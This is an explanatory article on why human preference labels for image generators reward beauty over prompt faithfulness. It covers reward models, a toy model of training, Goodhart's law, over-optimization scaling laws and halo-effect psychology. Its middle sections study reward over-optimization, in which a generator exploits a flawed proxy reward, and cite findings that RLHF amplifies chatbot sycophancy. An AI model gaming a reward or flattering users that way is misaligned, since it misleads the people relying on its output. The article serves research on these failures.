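# Why human preference labels favour beautiful images over faithful ones, and what this does to image generators

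## How image generators are trained on human choices

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Developers usually train it first on a very large collection of captioned images, then adjust it so that people like its output better. Much of this adjustment relies on data from people who compare two or more pictures made for the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. Researchers have begun to ask whether these choices also lead generators to produce pictures that don't match part of the prompt.

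*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows two pictures for the same prompt, which mentions two boats on a river. The picture on the left is more attractive, but the one on the right matches the prompt better, and Zhang and colleagues single out the boats. Suppose the more attractive picture lacks one of the boats and the plainer one has both. A rater who wants a poster may not mind, while one who is illustrating a story about two boats will mind a great deal. The record of the rater's choice contains the prompt, the two pictures and the winner, but no reason. If the more attractive picture wins, training on that record pushes the generator towards pictures like it, and nothing in the record marks the missing boat as a fault.

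Faithfulness is how fully and correctly an image shows what the prompt asks for. A faithful image has the right objects in the right number, with the right attributes and positions, and nothing extra. Many papers call this text-image alignment or prompt adherence. Aesthetic appeal is how attractive an image looks, regardless of the prompt, and covers qualities such as composition, light, colour and atmosphere.

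### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe a common version. In training, the developer takes a captioned picture and blends it with noise:

blend = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

Here t runs from 0, where the blend is the clean picture, to 1, where it is pure noise. A neural network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and must predict the difference between the noise and the picture. To make a new image, the program runs the process backwards. It starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate that difference for the given prompt, moves a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Fifty steps is typical. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different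 picture each time, so the program can easily produce several candidates for a person to compare.

The network's training target is the difference between the noise and the picture. This target doesn't measure whether people like the result, and it measures only indirectly whether the result matches the prompt. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason for further training on human judgements, and they list prompt faithfulness, texture and compositional harmony among the qualities that the original target doesn't capture directly. Developers therefore use human feedback partly in the hope of *improving* faithfulness.

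However, developers train generators on attractive images before any rater compares two outputs. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model trains for 700,000 steps at low resolution, 250,000 more at rising resolution, and then about 10,000 on images that the developers filtered strictly and selected by hand for high aesthetic quality. Training on human feedback comes only after that. A finished generator's tendency to produce polished images therefore has more than one source, and a test of whether preference labels are responsible has to compare the generator before and after the feedback stage.

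### Collecting the labels

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person chose as better. Some labels come from people using a generator for their own purposes. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which a user types a prompt, receives two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. These raters know what they meant by the prompt, which an outside judge can only guess.

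Other labels come from hired annotators. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rank between four and nine images for each prompt. A ranking of k images gives up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so nine images can supply 36 labels. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used 57 contractors without special training in art. For most of the *HPSv3* data (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Hired annotators work from written instructions, which differ in the relative weight they give to beauty and correctness.

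The largest collections of preference labels now come from public voting sites, where visitors compare images from two unnamed generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 5 million votes that the site Arena gathered between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 generators.

Nearly all of these labels give one overall winner. In the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, however, three annotators judged each pair separately on aesthetics, detail, faithfulness and overall quality. In such a dataset, the boat picture can win on one criterion and lose on another.

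### From labels to a score

People cannot look at every image a generator produces in training, so developers fit a model that predicts which images people would choose. A reward model scores a generator's outputs, either to evaluate the generator or to train it. A preference model is a reward model trained on preference labels.

The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output beats the other. In the notation of Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, slightly simplified, r(A) is the score of image A for a given prompt, and

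P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two images have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88% and a three-point lead to 95%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement between annotators, which is common in the data. In the ImageReward project, two annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs.

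Fitting the model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. For each label, the program computes a penalty, −log P(winner beats loser), which is small when the model gave that result a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. Suppose the model scores the striking boat picture one point above the plainer one. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the striking picture and 1.31 if the rater chose the plainer one, and the larger penalty produces a larger correction to the model. After corrections from hundreds of thousands of labels, the model's scores can be used to rank images that no rater has seen.

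In one variant, Kirstain and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each image. In another, Ma and colleagues replace each image's single score with a bell curve, whose width shows how uncertain the prediction is, and average the formula over the two curves. Xu and colleagues, working on Qwen-Image, did without pairs and instead had people rate each image from 1 to 5, then trained a model to reproduce the rating.

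Because the pairwise formula uses only differences between scores, a high score means that raters would probably prefer the picture to a lower-scoring one. The picture may still leave out part of the prompt. The score also combines every reason for the preference into one number. Su and colleagues point out that two images made for the same prompt often differ in style, visible defects and correctness at once. A model can therefore predict many winners from appearance without checking the contents.

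### The main scorers

A few scorers appear throughout the research, and two of them use no preference labels. One is the CLIP score, a rough measure of faithfulness. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions from the internet, converts an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and the score is how similar the two lists are.

Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted the LAION aesthetic predictor to people's ratings of how much they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor scores an image's appeal without using the prompt, so it cannot lower the score when the image leaves out a boat the prompt asked for.

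| Scorer | Built on | Human data behind it | Takes the prompt as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | CLIP | Captioned images; no preferences | Yes |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP's image features | Ratings of single images, 1 to 10 | No |
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text model | 136,892 pairs from annotators' rankings | Yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices by users of the Pick-a-Pic application | Yes |
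| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices by hired annotators | Yes |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,315 pairs, each judged on four counts | Yes, with the quality to be scored |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a larger vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | Yes |

The last five are preference models. MPS, by Zhang and colleagues, can score aesthetics, detail or faithfulness separately, while the other four each return a single score.

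### Three uses of the score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, find that reward models are used at several stages of building an image generator. Each use lets the raters' choices influence the finished generator in a different way.

Researchers use preference models' scores to rank generators. An older measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs without using the prompt. Preference models match human opinion far better. When Xu and colleagues compared six generators on real users' prompts, the average ImageReward score ranked them exactly as human judges did. The CLIP score agreed only partly with the judges, with a rank correlation of 0.60, and the Fréchet Inception Distance hardly at all, at 0.09. Results like these made preference scores a common benchmark. But they show only that the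 scores agree with overall human preference, and if that preference is biased towards beauty, the ranking will be too.

Developers also use the scores to filter both the images a generator is trained on and the images it produces. Schuhmann reports that the team behind the first version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, trained it on images that the LAION predictor scored 5 or higher. About 600 million captioned images met that threshold. Ma and colleagues filtered their preference dataset in a similar way, using an aesthetic predictor to select the top tenth of photographs in each category.

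When generating images, a developer can produce many candidates and keep the one a preference model scores highest. Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, using 100 images for each of 100 prompts. Human judges preferred PickScore's selection to an unselected image 71% of the time. For 90.5% of the prompts, PickScore's selection also had a higher CLIP score than the aesthetic predictor's selection, so a preference model does capture some information about faithfulness as well as beauty. Yet where PickScore and CLIP disagreed about a pair, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose the prettier image, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt. They made this observation in 2023 by inspecting examples and gave no count.

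The most consequential use is further training. The developer has the generator produce images, scores them, and changes the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. As Su and colleagues write the goal, training tries to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting version)

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The smaller β is, the further the generator can move to get a higher score. Some developers skip the score and train the generator directly on the winning and losing images, a method called direct preference optimization. This removes a step but uses the same labels, which still reflect whatever the raters rewarded. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that a fitted reward is only a proxy for human preferences, and that training can exploit its flaws.

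Some developers have stopped relying on a single preference score. Ban and colleagues, several of whom work at Arena, conclude that votes reflect aesthetics but barely reflect whether an image includes every requested object, so they add separate checks for this. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with four rewards, for faithfulness, aesthetics, text rendering and naturalness. The Qwen-Image team puts a faithfulness reward first because, as Xu and colleagues write, "a visually stunning image that ignores the specified content is a failed generation". These design choices show that developers take the problem seriously, but they do not measure how large it is.

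### Three claims about beauty and faithfulness

The concern about preference labels combines three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

Raters may simply value beauty, and that is legitimate. A person can notice that a boat the prompt asked for is missing and still prefer the more striking picture. The label then accurately records the person's preference, and it is a mistake to read it as a judgment of faithfulness. Asking the same person separately which picture better matches the prompt would fix this, because they would choose the plainer one.

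Beauty may also distort the judgement of correctness itself, so that raters credit a striking picture with matching the prompt better than it does. Psychologists call this a halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality raise one's judgement of unrelated qualities. Asking about correctness separately would not be enough, because the answers would still contain the error. To detect it, a researcher has to compare raters' answers with an independent check, such as a count of the boats.

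The remaining claim is that training on the labels makes generators less faithful. No finding about raters can settle it. Labels that favour beauty may do little harm if the more attractive pictures in the data are usually also the more correct ones, or if the KL penalty keeps the generator near its starting point. Faithfulness can also fall when the raters made no mistakes, through over-optimization, which is training on a reward beyond the point where a higher score still means a better output. A before-and-after test will show whether the generator has become less faithful than its starting version, but not whether it has improved less than it would have under a different reward.

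## When a single preference score lowers faithfulness: a simple model

Raters who care more about beauty than about faithfulness do not necessarily make a generator less faithful. The result also depends on whether the generator's more beautiful images tend to be its more faithful ones. A small mathematical model shows how. Each image gets a number b for its beauty and a number f for its faithfulness, and a rater values the image at

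u = αb + βf

where α and β are the weights the rater puts on the two qualities. The model is an illustration, and the values used in it here are not measurements.

### One vote

Suppose that beauty counts twice as much as faithfulness, so α = 2 and β = 1, and that both qualities run from 0 to 1. Image A is striking but gets part of the prompt wrong, with b = 0.8 and f = 0.8. Image B is plain and fully correct, with b = 0.4 and f = 1.0. Then

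value of A = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.4

value of B = 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.8

The Bradley–Terry formula turns A's lead of 0.6 into a winning probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. A wins most votes despite being less faithful, even though no rater has misjudged anything. B would win a majority only if raters weighted faithfulness more than twice as heavily as beauty, because A's lead in beauty is twice B's lead in faithfulness.

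A preference model that fitted these votes perfectly would score A 0.6 points above B, even though B is more faithful.

### From votes to a trained generator

Now let a developer train the generator to maximise u under a KL penalty of strength λ (β in Su and colleagues' notation). This problem has a known exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply to chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. For each prompt, the ideal trained model reweights the original one:

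new probability of an image = original probability × exp(u/λ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the original generator produced only A and B, equally often, then at λ = 1 the trained one would produce A 65% of the time, the same as A's share of the votes. At λ = 0.1 it would produce A about 400 times as often as B, and average faithfulness would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. A weak penalty can therefore make the generator almost always produce what only a modest majority of raters preferred.

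Faithfulness falls in this example because the more beautiful image is the less faithful one. A real generator can produce many images for a prompt, some both beautiful and correct. To represent them, let b and f each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so one unit is now one standard deviation. Their correlation, ρ, is positive if more beautiful images tend to be more faithful and negative if they tend to be less faithful.

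Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential slides it sideways without changing its width. The part of the reward that comes from faithfulness, exp(βf/λ), slides f upwards by β/λ. The part that comes from beauty, exp(αb/λ), slides b upwards by α/λ, and f moves with it by ρ times as much. Adding the two movements gives

change in average faithfulness = (β + αρ) / λ

With α = 2, β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the results are:

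| Correlation ρ | Change in beauty | Change in faithfulness | Change in raters' average value u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +2.20 | +1.30 | +5.05 |
| 0 | +2.00 | +0.50 | +4.25 |
| −0.25 | +1.88 | 0 | +3.75 |
| −0.4 | +1.80 | −0.30 | +3.45 |

If faithfulness fell by 0.3, the trained generator's average image would be more faithful than only about 38% of the original generator's images. Raters would still prefer the trained generator in every row of the table.

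### When faithfulness falls

Faithfulness falls in this model only if ρ is below −β/α, which is −0.25 when α = 2 and β = 0.5. If beauty and faithfulness are unrelated, any positive weight on faithfulness improves it. The strength of the KL penalty changes the size of the effect but not its direction, so halving λ doubles the loss from 0.3 to 0.6.

Even when faithfulness improves, a low weight on it makes the improvement smaller. In the row with ρ = 0, faithfulness rises by 0.5. If the developer rewarded faithfulness alone and let the generator move the same KL distance from its starting version, faithfulness would rise by 2.06. The mixed reward achieves about a quarter of that gain, but a before-and-after test would show only that faithfulness had improved.

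The same reasoning works without bell curves. Shapira and colleagues prove that training raises the average of any trait exactly when that trait has a positive covariance, across the original model's outputs, with the exponential weight exp(reward/λ). When the penalty is strong, the trait's covariance with the reward determines whether the average rises or falls. To test this on language models, they had reward models score 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, for each prompt. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The theory predicts both changes, although it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

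For a yes-or-no trait, such as a missing boat, the effect of training also depends on the original error rate. Moderate training adds few errors if the generator rarely makes the mistake to begin with. Suppose that every image without the second boat scores 0.6 points above every image with it, and λ = 1. If 30% of the original images lack the boat, training raises the share to 44%. If only 1% lack it, the share rises to 1.8%.

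The reward can favour complete pictures even when incomplete ones win most of the comparisons between them, so a dataset's win rates alone do not determine the direction of training. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction depends on the average log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Suppose the incomplete picture wins 60% of the votes in each of nine comparisons, but only 1% in a tenth, where the missing object is the whole point of the prompt. The tenth comparison outweighs the other nine, and the average favours the complete pictures.

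### When the reward model misreads the prompt

So far the reward has been the raters' own value, u. In practice the developer trains on a fitted reward model, whose weights may differ from the raters'. If that model ignores the prompt, its weight on faithfulness is zero, and any negative correlation between beauty and faithfulness lowers faithfulness. If it tends to score images higher when they get the prompt wrong, its weight on faithfulness is negative, and faithfulness can fall even when beauty and faithfulness are uncorrelated.

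Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested how well four scorers distinguish images that match a prompt from images that don't. They generated 27,500 images for 550 prompts and had three people judge whether each image matched its prompt. They calculated how often a matching image outscored a non-matching one for the same prompt, where 50% is chance. On prompts that specified a number of objects, such as "three deer", the rate was 73% for PickScore, 66% for ImageReward, 60% for CLIP and 57% for BLIP-2, an image-and-text model trained without preference labels. On prompts that named two different objects, it was 79% for PickScore and 77% for ImageReward.

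The two preference models thus reward faithfulness to some extent, and more reliably than the two scorers trained without preference labels. This is evidence against the idea that preference labels reflect only taste. But on counts, even PickScore ranked the wrong image first in about a quarter of the comparisons. Kim and colleagues also found that over-optimization was most noticeable when they trained on the scorers that agreed least with human judgements of how well an image matches its prompt.

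### What is known about the weights and the correlation

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images from 14 generators, rating them overall and on six separate qualities. The overall rating correlated strongly with aesthetics and every other quality except object adherence (whether the requested objects are present). Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to human preferences.

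In the simple model, however, the covariance between overall value and faithfulness is β + αρ, which also sets the direction of training. A weak link could come from a low weight on faithfulness or from a higher weight offset by a negative correlation. Either way, a value near zero would mean training hardly changes whether the objects appear. The result also depends on which part of faithfulness is measured, because raters' judgements of whether objects were in the right places did correlate strongly with their overall ratings.

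These comparisons mix images from different generators, while training reweights the images that one generator makes for one prompt. Strong generators tend to be better at everything, which can create a positive correlation across generators that does not exist within any one of them. *TIQA* (2026), a study of how well generators draw written words, separates the two cases. People rated 1,500 images from ten generators, five per prompt from each. Overall quality and text quality correlated at about 0.78 across all the images, and also tended to rise together when the generator and prompt stayed the same.

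For written words, ρ may well be positive, and training on overall preference could make the text more accurate. But garbled letters are ugly as well as wrong, so they may have lowered the overall rating directly. A missing boat leaves no visible flaw, so the correlation for object counts could be quite different. Neither study gives a value of ρ for beauty and faithfulness in general.

### What the model leaves out

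The model assumes that all raters use the same weights, whatever they want the image for. It also assumes that enough beauty can make up for any error, but some raters would reject a picture with a missing boat however good it looked. Finally, it leaves out the halo effect, in which beauty makes an image seem more faithful. If a rater perceives faithfulness as f + hb instead of f, the effective weight on beauty rises from α to α + βh, and a weaker negative correlation between beauty and faithfulness is enough to lower faithfulness.

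The model's use of bell curves is also a simplification. Faithfulness reaches its maximum when an image satisfies the whole prompt, but raters may keep rewarding extra polish. The correlation may also be different among the highest-scoring images than among ordinary ones.

### Goodhart's law

The model is based on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to what people want once they aim at it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin later reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Goodhart originally said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

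*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for the noise. For a developer who wants faithfulness, the raters' taste for beauty is the noise. In the row of the table with ρ = 0, raters' average value rises by 4.25, but only 0.25 of that comes from faithfulness. The measure therefore greatly overstates progress on faithfulness, although faithfulness does not fall.

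In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. In one example, Kim and colleagues generated up to 256 images for a prompt and kept the one BLIP-2 scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected images got worse, even though BLIP-2 is slightly better than chance at recognising when an image matches its prompt. BLIP-2 was not trained on preference labels, so raters' taste for beauty cannot explain the decline.

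The causal variant arises when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising one does not raise the other. A larger or better-trained generator may draw images that are both more beautiful and more faithful, so beauty and faithfulness are correlated across generators. Changing one generator's lighting and colour would make its images more beautiful but no more faithful. The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals, such as a company that tunes a generator to win a public vote.

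In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split a reward into the quantity the developer wants and an error. They prove that if the two are independent and extreme values of both are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty raises the wanted quantity without limit. If we treat beauty as the error, this extends the result for ρ = 0 well beyond bell curves, except that faithfulness has a ceiling.

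If extreme errors are more common ("heavy tails"), the guarantee fails. A model can then get a huge average reward from a few extreme outputs while staying close to its starting version and doing no better on what the developer wanted. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error has heavier tails than the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two language reward models, and they did not test image models.

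Kwa and colleagues also show that zero correlation between quality and error is not always enough for selection to improve quality. In their example, the error varies widely among outputs of middling quality and is zero for all others. Strong selection for reward then picks the middling outputs, and the gain in quality disappears. The equivalent for images would be a generator whose most spectacular pictures are all roughly average in faithfulness.

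### The multitask incentive problem

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a similar problem with proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity and creative thinking badly, so critics feared that teachers would neglect the qualities that are harder to measure.

In their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. The best rate of bonus for the measured task is proportional to

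B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly. The bonus should be smaller if the tasks compete for effort (C₁₂ positive) and larger if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ negative).

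The correlation ρ plays a similar part for image generators. If a developer could reward only beauty, faithfulness would change by αρ/λ, which is a gain if ρ is positive and a loss if it is negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, and the builder will do some work for a fixed wage, a punctuality bonus only draws effort away from care.

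The comparison with a worker is imperfect. A generator has no wage and no dislike of work, although the KL penalty limits how far training can move it from the original model, so moving it towards beauty leaves less room to move it towards faithfulness. Preference labels also reward faithfulness to some degree, and a developer can measure much of what they miss by checking images against the prompt.

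### Measured over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization, using language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimized against one of the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell.

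With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting version, two formulas fitted the gold score:

choosing the best of n answers: d × (p − q × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (p − q × log d)

The constants p and q depend on the reward model and the method. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = p/(2q) and returns to its starting level at d = p/q. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the decline.

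Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise could only have slowed the gains. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, while Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between the error and the true goal. The two explanations are compatible. In both, as in the simple model, a low weight on the goal is not enough to cause a loss. Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct preference optimization and related methods.

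Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of labels to the picture. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL distance. Extra distance stops helping once K exceeds about log M, and beyond that point the developer risks over-optimization. The returns to labelling are slow. Leaving constants aside, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 10%.

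In these experiments the gold model both supplies the labels and is used to measure success, so, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, their set-up cannot capture a mismatch between the labels and what people really want. If raters' labels favour beauty, that mismatch is already in the data, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of u more precise. In the row of the table with ρ = −0.4, the reward is exactly u, and faithfulness still falls by 0.3.

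## Psychology experiments on beauty, fluency and judgement

A researcher could easily test whether beauty distorts judgements of faithfulness by taking a picture that lacks one of two requested boats, retouching a copy to make it more attractive without changing its contents, and asking different people how well each version matches the prompt. Any difference in their answers would come from the retouching. Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind, but they have rarely asked people to judge something against a written request. Instead, they have asked about strangers' characters, the truth of trivia or how easy a cash machine is to use. The results show that making material attractive or easy to read can change how people judge its other qualities, but applying this finding to preference labels is an inference.

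### The halo effect

The best-known experiment on beauty and the halo effect is *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, by Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972). Sixty students looked at photographs of attractive, average and unattractive people and guessed their personalities and how their lives would turn out. The students credited attractive people with more desirable personalities and expected them to be more successful in most areas of life, according to Dion's later summary in *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness* (1990).

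Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, saw a weakness in experiments of this kind. The students had only a photograph, so they had to guess, and they may have relied on a general belief that good-looking people have pleasant characters. A stronger halo effect would change people's judgement of something they could assess for themselves. Raters can usually assess faithfulness for themselves, for example by counting the boats in a picture.

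Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who spoke English with a marked accent. He was warm and respectful towards his students in one film, and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students watched one film and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent from extremely appealing to extremely irritating. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. If the two groups were equal in size, the gap calculated from the published statistics is about 0.9 standard deviations for appearance, which is large by the usual conventions, and 0.7 to 0.75 for accent and mannerisms. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so the difference came from what he said.

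Most of the students denied that liking or disliking him had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version even believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A developer therefore learns little by asking raters whether an image's beauty influenced them.

In this experiment a general impression changed the judgement of looks. *Good conduct makes your face attractive* reports a similar result. People rated a face as more attractive when they believed its owner was honest, and the result held up in a second sample of varied ages. The concern about preference labels is the reverse, that looks change the judgement of other qualities. Nisbett and Wilson describe a closer case, an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974). Male students gave an essay a higher grade when they thought an attractive woman had written it than when they thought the writer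 was unattractive, especially if the essay was poor, even though they could read it and judge it on its merits. However, the beauty was the supposed author's, whereas a generated image contains both the beauty and the possible error.

*What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 2,748 raters scored original and beauty-filtered photographs of the same 462 people from 1 to 7. Each rater saw ten faces, never the same person twice, and did not know about the filter. The filter raised the median attractiveness rating of 96% of the faces and lowered none. Ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness rose too. The average rises in the table are approximate, calculated from the published averages and regression lines. The slope is the difference in a trait's rating between two faces one point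 apart in attractiveness.

| Trait | Average rise after filtering | Slope, original faces | Slope, filtered faces | Variation explained by attractiveness, original | Variation explained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 33% | 4% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18% | 7% |
| Sociability | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 36% | 32% |
| Happiness | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 26% | 19% |

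For comparison, average attractiveness ratings rose by about 1.4 points. A filter cannot make anyone more intelligent, so the rise in intelligence ratings is an error whatever the person's real intelligence. The rise in happiness ratings is harder to interpret, because the filter reshapes the eyes and lips and may have changed the person's expression.

Among the filtered faces, attractiveness explained very little of the remaining variation in perceived intelligence. Gulati and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain level, extra beauty has little further effect. If the same is true of generated images, beauty would distort a comparison between a plain image and a polished one more than a comparison between two polished ones.

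Other stereotypes can also counteract the effect of beauty on judgement. Raters found the women in the photographs more attractive than the men but less intelligent, and the filter widened the gap in perceived intelligence.

### Where the halo effect is weak or absent

The size of the halo effect depends heavily on which trait people are judging. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Eagly and colleagues (1991) found a moderate effect on average. It was largest for social competence, intermediate for intellectual competence, and close to zero for integrity and concern for others. None of these experiments measured how faithful an image seems, so the halo effect on that judgement may differ in size from the effect on perceived sociability.

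Some recent experiments found no halo effect. Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025), in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, gave 302 students an account of a student accused of plagiarism, next to an attractive or an unattractive face. The two groups differed by more than two standard deviations in how attractive they found the face, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 in their ratings of guilt, punishment and seriousness. The data were seven to eight times more probable if there was no halo effect than if there was one. A smaller experiment with 42 academic psychologists also found no effect. The account gave specific facts, such as the percentage of text that matched a published article, and raters may rely less on looks when they have such facts. The face and the account were no longer on the screen when participants answered, whereas image raters can normally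 see the pictures as they answer.

In *Influence of Physical Attractiveness and Gender on Patient Preferences*, about 280 people rated doctors offering online consultations. The more attractive doctors scored 5.28 for competence and the less attractive ones 5.10, a difference that could be due to chance. Attractiveness did raise the ratings from 4.95 to 5.45 when the doctor and participant were of different genders.

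Makin and colleagues warn that researchers may publish only the experiments that find a halo effect, which would make the published average too high. The evidence still supports a real effect on some judgements, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports a similar effect among 47 people who ranked pictures of faces. But we can't use a figure from the older literature as the size of the error in image labels.

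### Processing fluency and liking

One explanation of why beauty might affect other judgements is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in what they see or read. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* that ease of processing feels pleasant and that people attribute this feeling to the object itself. Symmetry, strong contrast and clear outlines make an object easier to take in, and art theorists have long listed them as sources of beauty.

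The main evidence comes from experiments that change how easily people process a picture without changing the picture itself. In one, Reber and colleagues showed people slightly degraded drawings of everyday objects. Just before each drawing, they flashed a faint outline of either the same object or a different one, too briefly for anyone to notice. People recognised the drawing faster and liked it more when the outline matched.

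Winkielman and Fazendeiro (2003) showed people a word before each picture. People liked pictures most after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock), and least after an unrelated word. Raters usually read a prompt before they see the images, so an image that shows what the prompt names should be easier to take in, and raters may like it more for that reason. Fluency could therefore favour faithfulness to some extent. It would probably help less when the prompt asks for two boats and the image shows one, since the word "boats" prepares a rater for a picture of one boat nearly as well as for a picture of two.

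In a follow-up, the researchers played music and told some participants that it might affect their feelings about the pictures. These participants did not like the easier pictures more. People can evidently discount a pleasant feeling if they think it comes from something irrelevant. A rater who enjoys an image's lighting has no reason to discount the feeling, because the lighting is part of the image.

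Fluency does not explain everything people like. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, cite other research in which people liked designs that were hard to process. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer complex patterns to simple ones. They suggest that the greatest pleasure comes when something looks difficult but turns out to be easy.

### Processing fluency and perceived truth

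People also use ease of processing as a sign that a statement is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants were more likely to call a statement true when it was easy to read.

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found a similar effect of rhyme. Their participants judged how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" seemed more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. *A Behavioral and Biological Analysis of Aesthetics* connects this result with the heavy use of rhyme in advertising. Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*,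 found that people more readily believed claims attributed to someone with an easily pronounced name.

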